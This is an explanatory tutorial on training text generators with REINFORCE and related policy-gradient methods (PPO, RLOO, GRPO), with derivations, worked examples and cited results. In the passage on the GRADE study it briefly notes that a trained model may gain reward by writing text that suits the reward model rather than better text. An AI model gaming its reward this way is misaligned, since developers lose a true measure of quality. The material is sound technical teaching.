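# Training text generators with REINFORCE on scores that cannot be differentiated: BLEU, BERTScore and task success

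## Why can a text generator not be trained on BLEU or task success by ordinary backpropagation?

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, trains a machine-learning system using only the score that each finished output receives. Researchers have since used it, or close relatives of it, to train programs that translate, summarise, hold conversations and write code. Ordinary neural network training also requires knowing how the score would change if each of the network's parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts, changed slightly. For text, this usually cannot be calculated, partly because of how a network produces text and partly because of the scores people care about. These scores include BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one, and a simple record of whether a program ran.

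### How a generator writes and learns

A text generator is a neural network that writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries. The network takes the input (a German sentence, say, or a question) together with the tokens written so far, and computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. A program then either draws a token at random according to those probabilities or takes the most probable one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a generator a policy. As Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, set out, the probability of a whole output y for an input x is the product of the probabilities at each step:

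p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Cross-entropy training, the usual way to train a generator, requires a reference, which is a text that the trainers treat as a correct output, such as a professional's translation of the German sentence. At each position in the reference, it raises the probability of the token that comes next. The loss, which training is meant to lower, is the sum of −log p over the reference tokens, where p is the probability the generator gave to each token. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11.

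Backpropagation computes the derivative of this loss with respect to every parameter (the gradient), which is then used to update the parameters. It works backwards through the calculation that produced the loss, multiplying together the derivatives of the steps. If a step has no usable derivative, backpropagation cannot carry the gradient through it to earlier steps. Cross-entropy training has no such step, because the reference fixes all the tokens in advance. The generator therefore chooses no tokens during training, and the loss is a smooth function of its probabilities.

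### Why train on whole outputs at all

During cross-entropy training, the generator predicts each token from text that a person wrote, but in use it predicts from its own earlier output. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called this mismatch exposure bias. They expected it to make errors accumulate, because one odd token produces a beginning unlike those in the training data, which makes another odd token more likely.

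How much harm this does is less clear than the early papers assumed. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on continuations of up to 512 tokens, using a second copy fine-tuned on Wikipedia text as a substitute for an ideal writer. Total error would grow in proportion to length if earlier errors did not make later ones more likely, and with the square of length in the worst case. The measured growth was close to the square. Compared with no accumulation, error was about 61% higher when the generator always took its most probable token and 39% higher when it sampled.

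He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They gave a language model either real Wikipedia beginnings or beginnings it had written itself, and scored what it wrote next. BLEU scores after real beginnings were 0.998 to 1.003 times those after the model's own, with no upward trend as the beginnings got longer. The model often recovered and wrote passable text even after beginnings whose words had been shuffled. The two results may be compatible, since He and colleagues scored short stretches for general quality, while Arora and colleagues added up divergence over a long text, which can drift while staying fluent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar problem in newer systems. Language models do worse on long tasks when their context contains their own earlier mistakes,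 and shortening the history helps.

Correcting exposure bias does not require a reward, though. Scheduled sampling, an early remedy, mixes the generator's own tokens into the beginnings it sees during training but keeps the reference as the target. Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that the target can then fail to fit what the generator has written. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the generator has written "I took a walk", the target for the next position is "walk" again. On-policy distillation, a current method, avoids this by having a stronger teacher model supply the target for each next token in the student's own text. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) applies it to compressed models. This method addresses the mismatch in beginnings without scoring a finished text.

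One historical motive for training on whole-text scores is that cross-entropy rewards a generator for predicting reference tokens one by one, while people judge the whole text it produces. If a translation drops the word "not", the error is at a single token, and the loss has no special penalty for that token. Ranzato and colleagues showed that the choice of training metric matters even when the metrics are fairly similar. Their summariser scored 9.32 on BLEU when trained on BLEU with a blend of cross-entropy and REINFORCE, 8.16 with cross-entropy alone, and 5.80 when trained on ROUGE, which measures how much of the reference's wording the output recovers. Training on one metric can therefore improve that score but leave another lower than cross-entropy alone would.

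The number that takes the place of the token-by-token loss is the reward: a single score for a finished output, which training tries to raise on average. Rewards for text come in two broad kinds:

- A metric-based reward comes from an automatic measure of text quality, usually a comparison with a reference. A program that translates a restaurant menu and earns points for matching a professional translator's wording receives one.
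- A task-based reward records whether the text achieved its purpose. If a program writes directions to the station, the reward is 1 when the traveller arrives and 0 when they do not, however the directions read.

Task-based rewards also cover cases where no reference exists. Heidelberg University's *Taming Wild Reward Functions* gives the example of a system that turns questions into database queries. Few people can write the correct query, but many can supply the correct answer, so the trainers run the generated query and compare its result with that answer. In *NeuroMAS* (2026), a study of language models trained jointly as a team, the reward for generated code is 1 if the code passes its unit tests (small automatic checks of what a program does) and 0 otherwise.

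### Where the gradient stops

Suppose a captioning program has written "a photo of a" and now gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4. It picks the more probable token, "cat". If a small change in the parameters raises 0.6 to 0.61, the program still writes "cat", so the caption's score stays the same under any metric. The derivative of the score is therefore zero. The caption changes only when the two probabilities cross at 0.5, and there the score jumps, so it has no derivative. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, state this as a general property of argmax, the operation of picking the largest of several numbers.

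Drawing the token at random does not get around this. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from a known way to make random draws, which is to add an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability and pick the token with the largest sum. This picks each token with exactly its assigned probability. The randomness comes only from the added numbers, which do not depend on the parameters, and the remaining step is still an argmax.

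The expected reward, which is the average over many draws, does change smoothly, however, so it has a gradient. If "cat" earns 1 and "dog" earns 0, the expected reward is 0.6, and the same small change in the parameters moves it to 0.61. Computing the gradient exactly is difficult because the calculation has to include every text the generator could write. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the low end of what Ranzato and colleagues had in mind, there are 10⁴⁰ possible texts of ten words. REINFORCE instead estimates the gradient from a handful of sampled outputs.

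All of this holds for any scorer, but many scorers would block the gradient even if the generator's output were smooth. BLEU counts matching word sequences, and because a sequence either matches or does not, the formula cannot score a word that is 60% "cat". When the score comes from a search engine, a test suite or a customer's reply, the trainers may not even have a formula, only the result.

BERTScore can be differentiated, but Jauregi Unanue, Parnell and Piccardi (2021), in *BERTTune*, still could not train a translation system on it by plain backpropagation. BERTScore uses BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each token of the output and the reference into a vector (a list of numbers that reflects meaning in context), and then measures how closely the vectors match. An output with "kitten" where the reference has "cat" can still earn most of the credit. The gradient passes from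 the score through BERT to the vector for each output token and indicates how that vector should change. But the translation system outputs each token as an entry number in a vocabulary, such as 4,127, which cannot be adjusted by a fraction. The same problem applies to any neural network that scores text, including the reward models that developers train on human preferences.

### Ways round it that keep backpropagation

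Continuous relaxations replace the chosen token with a blend. In the caption example, the next stage of the calculation would receive 60% of the vector for "cat" plus 40% of the vector for "dog", and these proportions do vary smoothly with the parameters. The best-known version is the Gumbel-softmax, which Jang and colleagues and Maddison and colleagues devised independently. It keeps the random numbers from the trick above but swaps argmax for a smooth function, so that token i gets the weight

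yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

where πᵢ is the token's probability, gᵢ its random number, and τ a setting called the temperature. At a low temperature nearly all the weight falls on one token, as in real text, but the gradients become noisy. At a high temperature the gradients are steadier and the blend resembles no real token. Either way the result is the gradient of the blended problem, which differs from that of the original (statisticians call it biased). A "straight-through" variant passes the real token forwards and uses the blend's derivative on the way back, which is also an approximation.

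The scorer must also accept blended tokens, which rules out search engines, test suites, people and BLEU in its ordinary form. A neural scorer can accept them only if it shares the generator's vocabulary, and even then it may judge them badly. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that the reward model did not see blended tokens in training.

Results with text have been mixed. In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues tried a simple relaxation that fed a weighted mixture of the most probable words into the next step. It scored about the same as cross-entropy training on translation (17.77 against 17.74 BLEU) and slightly worse on summarisation and image captions, though the loss in that experiment was still cross-entropy. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues used the Gumbel-softmax to train on BERTScore, and gained at most 0.76 points of BERTScore and 0.58 of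 BLEU over four language pairs. To save time, they kept feeding the system the beginnings of reference translations, so their method addressed the gap between loss and metric but not exposure bias.

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) reports a more favourable result from training a language model with four billion parameters to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The straight-through version reached an average reward of 0.763, against 0.617 for REINFORCE and 0.510 for PPO, a more elaborate policy-gradient method, and its gradients were much less noisy. The experiment covered one small task, with outputs of at most 64 tokens and the same learning rate for every method. The same reward model provided the training signal and the final score, and the straight-through generator moved much further from the original model than the REINFORCE one did, so some of the gain may come from text that suits the reward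 model rather than from better reviews.

Another approach keeps the scorer and changes the training data. The trainers sample several outputs for each input, keep those with the highest reward, and run ordinary cross-entropy training on them as if they were references. Any scorer works, because it is used only to select outputs. However, this method discards the information in the failures. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that this loses fairly little accuracy on mathematics problems. With a seven-billion-parameter model, a refined version of the method averaged 56.1%, against 56.3% for GRPO, a relative of REINFORCE that compares each output with others for the same input. But the generator's outputs quickly became less varied, and GRPO overtook the method after a slower start.

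Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a much larger gap on a synthetic counting task, with GRPO ahead by 8 to 11 percentage points. About a third of the problems in the mixed-difficulty training set were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct samples that Chaudhry kept, because the model seldom solved them. Part of the difference between the two studies probably comes from when the samples were drawn. Xiong and colleagues drew fresh samples as the model improved, while Chaudhry, in the main comparison, drew them once from the untrained model. When Chaudhry repeated the sampling over three rounds, it closed 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap.

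## How does REINFORCE get a gradient from the score alone?

REINFORCE raises the expected reward without changing what any text scores. It only changes how often the generator writes each text.

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) derived REINFORCE for networks whose units produce random outputs and all receive the same score. The name stands for the update rule, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility." In today's terms, each parameter changes by the product of a learning rate, the reward minus a baseline (a number subtracted to reduce noise), and the derivative of the log-probability of the output.

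### The derivation

Take one input and leave it out of the notation. The expected reward is a sum over every text y that the generator could write, with each text's reward r(y) weighted by its probability p(y):

E[r(y)] = Σ p(y) r(y)

Write ∇ for the derivatives with respect to all the parameters. The reward of a particular text, say "a photo of a dog", is the same number whatever the parameters are, so it stays outside the derivative as a constant multiplier:

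∇E[r(y)] = Σ r(y) ∇p(y)

This is already the exact gradient, and r has no derivative in it. But the sum still runs over every possible text, and sampling cannot estimate it yet, because its terms no longer carry the weights p(y) that would make it an average over the generator's outputs. The chain rule puts the weights back. The derivative of log p(y) is ∇p(y)/p(y), so ∇p(y) equals p(y)∇log p(y), and substituting gives

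∇E[r(y)] = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y) = E[r(y) ∇log p(y)]

The right-hand side is an average over texts the generator writes. A program can therefore draw one text, get its score, and multiply that score by the gradient of the text's log-probability. One product may point in a poor direction, but the average over many draws approaches the exact gradient. Williams proved that this holds when any baseline is subtracted from the score, provided the baseline does not depend on the sampled output and all parameters share one learning rate.

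REINFORCE still relies mostly on backpropagation. Williams showed that if only the output units of a network are random, ordinary backpropagation can compute the derivative of the log-probability through the rest of the network. A text generator is such a network. Once it has drawn its tokens, they are treated as fixed, like the reference tokens in cross-entropy training, and the score then multiplies the gradient as a plain number.

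The second line of the derivation fails if the reward depends on the parameters. In *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, the model writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then gives to a reference answer. Changing the parameters changes both the reward for a given piece of reasoning and how often the model produces it, so the gradient gains a second term. This term is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient on the reference answer, multiplied by the reward.

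### One reward for every token

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum, and the gradient of one sampled text becomes

r(y) · [∇log p(y₁) + ∇log p(y₂ | y₁) + ∇log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …]

The same r(y) multiplies every token's term in the gradient. Suppose a program directs a traveller to the station with "turn right at the church and walk passed the bank", and earns a reward of 1 because the traveller arrives. The update raises the probability of "right", which helped the traveller get there, and of "passed", which is a spelling mistake, with the same weight. Working out which tokens deserve the reward is the credit-assignment problem, and a single score for the whole text does not identify them.

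REINFORCE solves the problem only statistically. Over many samples, directions with "right" succeed more often than directions with "left", so the updates on average favour "right". Travellers arrive equally often whether they read "passed" or "past", so the updates at that position cancel out on average, and the spelling neither improves nor gets worse. Williams described the method as measuring the correlation between local variations in behaviour and the overall result. The method needs many samples, and more for longer texts, because the variation caused by all the other tokens obscures each token's effect.

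Williams's 1992 paper includes an "episodic" version of REINFORCE for networks that act over several time steps and receive one reward at the end, as a text generator does. This version was especially slow in early simulations, and Williams attributed this to its spreading credit or blame "uniformly over all past times". When rewards arrive during the episode, it is better to credit each step only with the rewards that follow it, but this does not help when the only reward comes after the last token.

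Current systems still work largely this way. *ARCA* (2026), a paper on credit assignment in language models, describes the standard practice of computing one advantage per output (the reward minus the baseline) and giving it to every token. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) calls the mismatch between one advantage and many tokens a bottleneck. For tasks that return more than a number, such as a compiler's error message, it studies a remedy in which a copy of the model sees the message and supplies a target for each token. PPO instead trains a second network to predict the reward from each point in the text, so different tokens can have different advantages.

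Many programs divide the sum over tokens by the number of tokens, a step that Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is not part of the formal derivation. In Lambert's example, two outputs of four and seven tokens have the same advantage, but after the division each token in the short output gets a gradient of 0.25 and each token in the long one gets 0.14. If both outputs were wrong, each token in the long one would be discouraged less.

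### The sampled token as its own target

At each step the network produces one number for every vocabulary entry, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The gradient of the loss at this point shows what REINFORCE changes. Let p be the list of probabilities, and let a "one-hot" list have a 1 for one chosen token and 0 everywhere else. For cross-entropy training the gradient on the logits is

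p − one-hot(reference token)

and for REINFORCE it is

(r − b) · (p − one-hot(sampled token))

where b is the baseline. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so cross-entropy always raises the logit of the reference token and lowers the others. REINFORCE makes the same adjustment with the sampled token in the reference's place, scaled by how far the reward exceeds the baseline. Ranzato and colleagues accordingly call the sampled word a surrogate target. If the reward is below the baseline, the sign flips and the update makes the sampled token less likely.

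In the earlier caption example, "cat" had a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4. If the program draws "dog", receives a reward of 1 and uses no baseline, the logit of "dog" rises by 0.6 times the learning rate and that of "cat" falls by the same amount. Training on a human caption with "dog" in that place would produce the same update. With a reward of 0.5, the changes are half as large.

The formula also links REINFORCE to keeping the best samples and training on them as if they were references. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) point out in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that the two procedures are the same if successes earn 1, failures earn 0, there is no baseline and all the samples come from a fixed model. With a baseline, REINFORCE also makes the generator less likely to produce the samples that failed.

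### Three outputs worked through

Suppose a generator can write only three texts, A, B and C, and picks one through a single softmax. Their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so the generator most often writes the worst text. The expected reward is

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36

With so few texts, the exact gradient is easy to compute. For each logit, it is the text's probability times (reward − 0.36), which gives −0.096 for A, 0.042 for B and 0.054 for C. Training follows this gradient to increase the reward, so A should become less likely, and B and C more likely.

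REINFORCE does not have these numbers. It draws one text and multiplies its reward by the one-hot list minus the probabilities. Without a baseline, there are three possible updates:

| Text drawn | Probability | Reward | Update to A | Update to B | Update to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.08 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.30 | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.54 | −0.27 | +0.81 |
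| Weighted average | | 0.36 | −0.096 | +0.042 | +0.054 |

The most common draw is A, the worst text, and drawing it makes it more likely. Its reward of 0.2 is low but positive, and without a baseline any positive reward raises the probability of whatever the generator wrote. With a learning rate of 1, this update moves the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.63 and lowers the expected reward from 0.36 to 0.349, whereas a step along the exact gradient would have raised it to 0.374. The average update still matches the exact gradient, as the bottom row shows, because draws of B and C are rarer but produce much larger updates. For A's logit, the average is 0.6 × 0.08 − 0.3 × 0.30 − 0.1 × 0.54 = −0.096.

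An actual training run, however, is a sequence of single draws, and an unlucky run can settle permanently on a worse output. If A comes up often enough at the start, its probability approaches 1, the generator almost never draws B or C, and the updates shrink towards zero. Williams compared this to a biased random walk between two absorbing barriers. The walk tends towards the better end but can finish at the worse one. With two possible outputs and deterministic positive rewards, a baseline between the two rewards removes this risk, because every update then favours the better output.

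Now give all three texts a reward of 1. A draw of A changes the logits by (0.4, −0.3, −0.1), a draw of B by (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1), and a draw of C by (−0.6, −0.3, 0.9). Weighted by their probabilities, these add up to zero for every logit. The same is true of any generator, because probabilities always sum to 1:

E[∇log p(y)] = Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

A constant reward has an expected gradient of zero, so adding the same amount to every reward does not change the expected gradient. This is why subtracting a baseline is safe. Each individual update still changes the generator, so training on a constant reward can change it in practice.

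### The training loop, and how it breaks silently

In outline, the whole method is short:

```
repeat:
    take a batch of inputs x
    for each x:
        y    = tokens sampled from the current generator
        r    = score(x, y)
        b    = baseline(x)              # must not depend on y
        adv  = stop_gradient(r - b)     # treat as a plain number
        logp = sum over t of log p(y[t] | x, y[1..t-1])
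    loss = -average over the batch of adv * logp
    backpropagate the loss and update the generator
    discard the samples
```

The loss is used only to produce the right gradient, and its value does not measure how well the generator writes. A program with a bug can run without an error message and show a falling loss while it trains the generator on something other than the reward.

One such mistake is to leave out the stop_gradient, the instruction that makes backpropagation treat a quantity as constant. Without a baseline, the loss for one text is r times −log p, and −log p is positive. If C has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 0.9, its loss is 0.9 × 2.30, or 2.07. Raising the probability of C lowers the loss, but so does lowering the reward. With most scorers, training can't lower the reward this way because no gradient flows from the score to the generator's parameters. But developers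 often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from an earlier model, and they compute this penalty from the generator's log-probabilities. If gradients pass through the penalty, part of each update tends to lower the reward.

If the generator's own network predicts the baseline b, training can inflate the prediction without improving any text, because raising b reduces the difference from the score, r − b, and so lowers the loss. Ranzato and colleagues predicted the baseline from the generator's internal state with a small separate regressor, trained with its own squared-error loss. They did not backpropagate that error into the generator, to prevent feedback loops.

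The trainer must also use the log-probability of the tokens that the generator sampled. Converting those tokens to text for scoring is fine, since the reward can be any function of the output. But if the trainer receives only the text and tokenizes it again, the new tokens may differ from the sampled ones. For example, the generator may have produced "The" as "T" followed by "he", while the standard encoding has "The" as a single token. The trainer then adjusts the probability of a token that the generator never sampled.

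Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, deliberately split tokens in the outputs of a half-billion-parameter model learning three-digit addition, then compared the updates from the same outputs before and after the splits. Splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as switching to a different batch of problems did. The shifts also shared a direction across batches, so they would not simply average out over a long run.

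In practice the problem is probably small. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded ordinary outputs from four models, at most 0.08% of the tokens changed. They also trained pairs of models on a fixed set of outputs, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model trained on the original tokens ended up more accurate in 14 of 18 pairs, but the confidence interval for the average difference across all pairs included zero. Passing the sampled token numbers directly to the trainer avoids the problem.

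Stale samples are a more serious problem, because the derivation holds only for texts drawn from the generator being updated. Suppose the texts in the three-output example came from an older copy of the generator with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The average update is then (−0.058, 0.001, 0.057), so almost none of the push towards B remains. With a constant reward of 1, the average update is (0.1, −0.1, 0) instead of zero. This is the old probabilities minus the current ones, so the update pulls the generator back towards its older copy even though every text gets the same reward.

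Marek and Ryabinin call this pull drift. It can occur even with no delay, because large systems usually generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two round numbers differently. In one four-bit number format, for example, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 comes to 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) comes to 2. The error can build up because the sampling copy receives the trainer's new parameters after every step and distorts them again, whereas drift towards a fixed model would eventually stop.

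Comparing each reward with the average for the same input reduces drift but does not remove it. As *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also explains, the advantages average to zero over whole outputs but not at each point within them. After a promising beginning, the expected advantage is positive and the update moves the generator towards the sampling copy, while after a mistake it is negative and the update moves the generator away.

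The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each update by the text's current probability divided by its probability under the copy that generated it. In the example, the weights are 0.86 for A, 1.5 for B and 1 for C, and the weighted updates equal the exact gradient on average. The ratio can become very large for rare tokens, so programs usually cap it. Lambert describes one system that uses a cap of 2. A cap prevents single updates from dominating but reintroduces some of the bias.

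Marek and Ryabinin compute the drift from the next-token probabilities and subtract it directly. In the three-output example, this leaves (−0.091, 0.034, 0.057), which is close to the exact gradient. They tested the method on models of 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, with sampling copies stored at reduced numerical precision. It matched or beat the importance-sampling methods, and its advantage grew as precision fell. When precision was only mildly reduced, uncorrected REINFORCE trained stably for 800 steps and did about as well as the corrected versions.

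## Why are the gradient estimates so noisy, and what reduces the noise?

The average of many REINFORCE estimates approaches the exact gradient, but a single estimate can be far from it. In the three-output example, texts A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The exact gradient on the logits is (−0.096, 0.042, 0.054). Without a baseline, sampling C gives an update more than eight times as long as the exact gradient.

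### How large the noise is

A common measure of the noise is the total variance: the average squared distance between the estimate and the exact gradient. It equals the average squared length of the estimate minus the squared length of the exact gradient. An update is the advantage multiplied by the one-hot list minus the probabilities. The squared length of that second factor, written w here, is 0.26 for A, 0.86 for B and 1.26 for C. It is largest for C because the generator gives C the lowest probability. With no baseline, the average squared length is

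0.6 × 0.26 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.86 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 1.26 × 0.9² = 0.173

Subtracting 0.014, the squared length of the exact gradient, from 0.173 leaves a total variance of 0.159. The typical error is the square root of this variance, about 0.40, while the gradient's length is only 0.12. C contributes more than half of the 0.173, although it is drawn only one time in ten.

Much of this noise comes from the overall level of the rewards, which is irrelevant to which text is better. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the exact gradient unchanged but raises the total variance from 0.159 to 1.25. Longer texts also make the gradient estimates noisier. The gradient of a text's log-probability is a sum with one term per token, and its average squared norm is the sum of the terms' average squared norms. If the tokens are broadly alike, the estimate from a 200-token text therefore has about ten times the variance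 of one from a 20-token text with the same spread of rewards.

Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n, but every extra sample requires generating and scoring another text. Subtracting a baseline from the reward takes much less computation. In the example, subtracting the mean reward of 0.36 lowers the variance to 0.032, about as much as drawing five times as many texts would.

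### Why a baseline does not change the average

Let b be a number that does not depend on the sampled output y. Then

E[(r(y) − b) ∇log p(y)] = E[r(y) ∇log p(y)] − b · E[∇log p(y)]

and the last term is zero: as the example with constant rewards showed, ∇log p(y) averages to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, give this proof and add that b may depend on the generator's parameters. It may also depend on the input, or be random, as long as it is independent of y once the input is fixed.

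The proof fails if b depends on y, because we cannot then factor b out of the sum. In the extreme case where b is the reward of y itself, every update is zero.

The same argument applies to each token. Given the tokens written so far, the probabilities of the next token also add up to 1, so the baseline for a token may depend on everything the generator wrote before it.

### The best constant

The exact gradient does not depend on b, so the constant with the least variance is the one that minimises the average squared length of the update, Σ p w (r − b)². Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives Σ p w (r − b) = 0, and therefore

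b = Σ p w r / Σ p w = 0.2736 / 0.54 ≈ 0.507

This is an average of the rewards in which each text counts in proportion to its probability and to the squared length of its gradient. It exceeds the plain mean of 0.36 because C has both the highest reward and the longest gradient. For any constant b, the total variance in the example is 0.020 + 0.54 (b − 0.507)²:

| Baseline | Value | Total variance |
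|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.159 |
| Reward of the most probable text (A) | 0.2 | 0.071 |
| Mean reward | 0.36 | 0.032 |
| Best constant | 0.507 | 0.020 |
| A baseline set too high | 1.2 | 0.280 |

No constant removes the last 0.020, which comes from the random choice of text. A badly chosen baseline can also be worse than none.

In a real network, w involves the gradient for all the parameters, so finding it for every output takes a lot of computation. Most methods therefore estimate the mean reward instead, and they differ in how they do so.

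### Running averages and critics

The oldest practical baseline, discussed in Williams's 1992 paper, is a running average of past rewards. It takes almost no compute, but it is the same for every input. Suppose a translation system usually scores 0.8 on short weather reports and 0.2 on legal contracts, and the running average is 0.5. Training then pushes up the probability of nearly every sampled translation of a weather report, including the poor ones, and pushes down the probability of nearly every sampled translation of a contract.

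A learned baseline predicts the reward for each input separately. Ranzato and colleagues used a small regressor for this in 2015. Later systems often use a separate network, called a critic, which reads the input and the text so far and predicts the final reward. The critic must also be trained, and its predictions lag behind the generator as it changes.

PPO, the best-known method with a critic, is REINFORCE with two additions: the critic and a rule for reusing samples. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the generator sampled it, and let A be its advantage. For each token, PPO maximises

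min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip keeps ρ within the stated range and ε is often 0.2. On the first update ρ is 1 and its gradient is ∇log p, so the gradient of the expression is A∇log p, exactly as in REINFORCE. The clipping matters only when the trainer takes further steps on the same samples. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10 at sampling, it gets no further push from that batch once its probability passes 0.12. As de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, put it, PPO without its baseline reduces to REINFORCE with clipping and several passes over each batch.

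The main drawback of a critic is the memory it needs. De Oliveira and colleagues count four models in a typical PPO run on human preferences: the generator, the critic, a frozen copy of the earlier generator and the reward model. The critic is often as large as the generator, though the two can share parameters.

### The generator's own best guess

In self-critical sequence training, Rennie and colleagues replaced the critic with the score of one extra caption. For each image, their captioning program samples a caption and also writes a "greedy" one by taking the most probable word at every step. The greedy caption's score is the baseline, so each sample is compared with what the program would produce in use. The method requires generating one additional text per input, but no gradient has to be computed for it.

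They trained captioning systems on CIDEr, a metric that compares a caption's word sequences with those in several human captions and gives more weight to the informative ones. The scores, averaged over four training runs from different random starts, were 110.4 with plain REINFORCE, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the greedy baseline. The cross-entropy model they started from scored about 98, so most of the improvement came from plain REINFORCE, and the baselines added about three points.

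The greedy output's score is a poor estimate of the mean reward when that output is unusually good or bad. Early in Rennie and colleagues' training, most samples scored well below the greedy caption, and the gradient variance was higher than with the learned baseline during the first pass through the data. In the three-output example, the greedy output scores below the mean because it is A, the worst text. The variance is 0.071, more than twice what it is with the mean reward as the baseline.

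Dognin, Melnyk and colleagues (2021) point out in *ReGen* that a sample is wasted if it is identical to the greedy output, because their rewards cancel and the generator learns nothing from that input. This becomes more common as a generator grows more confident. They used self-critical training to teach T5, a pretrained language model, to convert between text and lists of facts. Compared with cross-entropy training, BLEU for writing text from facts rose from 0.553 to 0.563, while the exact-match score for extracting facts from text fell from 0.723 to 0.720.

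### Several outputs for the same input

Averaging the rewards of several outputs for the same input gives an estimate of the mean reward without a critic or a greedy output. The leave-one-out baseline compares each output's reward with the average reward of the others. Because this average excludes the output's own reward, it satisfies the condition in the proof. *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) described the method, which is now usually called RLOO.

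Luo (2020) tested the idea on image captioning in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, using five samples per image, and traced it to a 2016 paper by Mnih and Rezende. Compared with the greedy baseline, it raised CIDEr from 126.6 to 129.6 on a Transformer and from 122.7 to 123.9 on an older network design. With longer training and larger batches, the older design gained an average of 0.6 over five runs. The gradient variance was lower than with the greedy baseline throughout.

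Averaging the baseline over more samples makes the updates less noisy. When Luo used a single other sample as the baseline, the score was 122.1, slightly below the 122.7 with the greedy baseline, because one reward is a noisy estimate of the mean reward. In the three-output example, the variance of one output's update is 0.059 with one other output as the baseline and 0.041 with three, and it approaches 0.032 as the number grows.

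*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied RLOO to training large language models on human preferences. It argued that PPO's machinery was mostly unnecessary there, because the generator is already well trained and its updates are far less erratic than those of a model trained from scratch. RLOO did better than PPO in its experiments. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) found more mixed results when training a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics. RLOO beat PPO on two of four tests (83.9% against 81.1%, and 70.6% against 69.4%) and lost on the other two.

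### GRPO and the division by the standard deviation

GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, also samples a group of outputs for each input. It subtracts the whole group's mean reward from each output's reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and uses PPO's clipping. If four outputs earn rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.287.

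| Output | Reward | Mean of the other three | RLOO advantage | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.533 | −0.333 | −0.25 | −0.87 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.433 | +0.067 | +0.05 | +0.17 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.533 | −0.333 | −0.25 | −0.87 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.300 | +0.600 | +0.45 | +1.57 |

The group mean includes the output's own reward, so it breaks the condition in the proof. This is harmless because subtracting the group mean from each reward gives the RLOO advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of outputs in the group. For a group of four, the factor is three quarters. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for the difference.

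Dividing by the standard deviation changes what training optimises. If the four rewards had been 0.02, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.09, the RLOO advantages would be a tenth as large, but the GRPO advantages would be unchanged. With GRPO, differences too small to matter on one input can therefore count as much as large differences on another.

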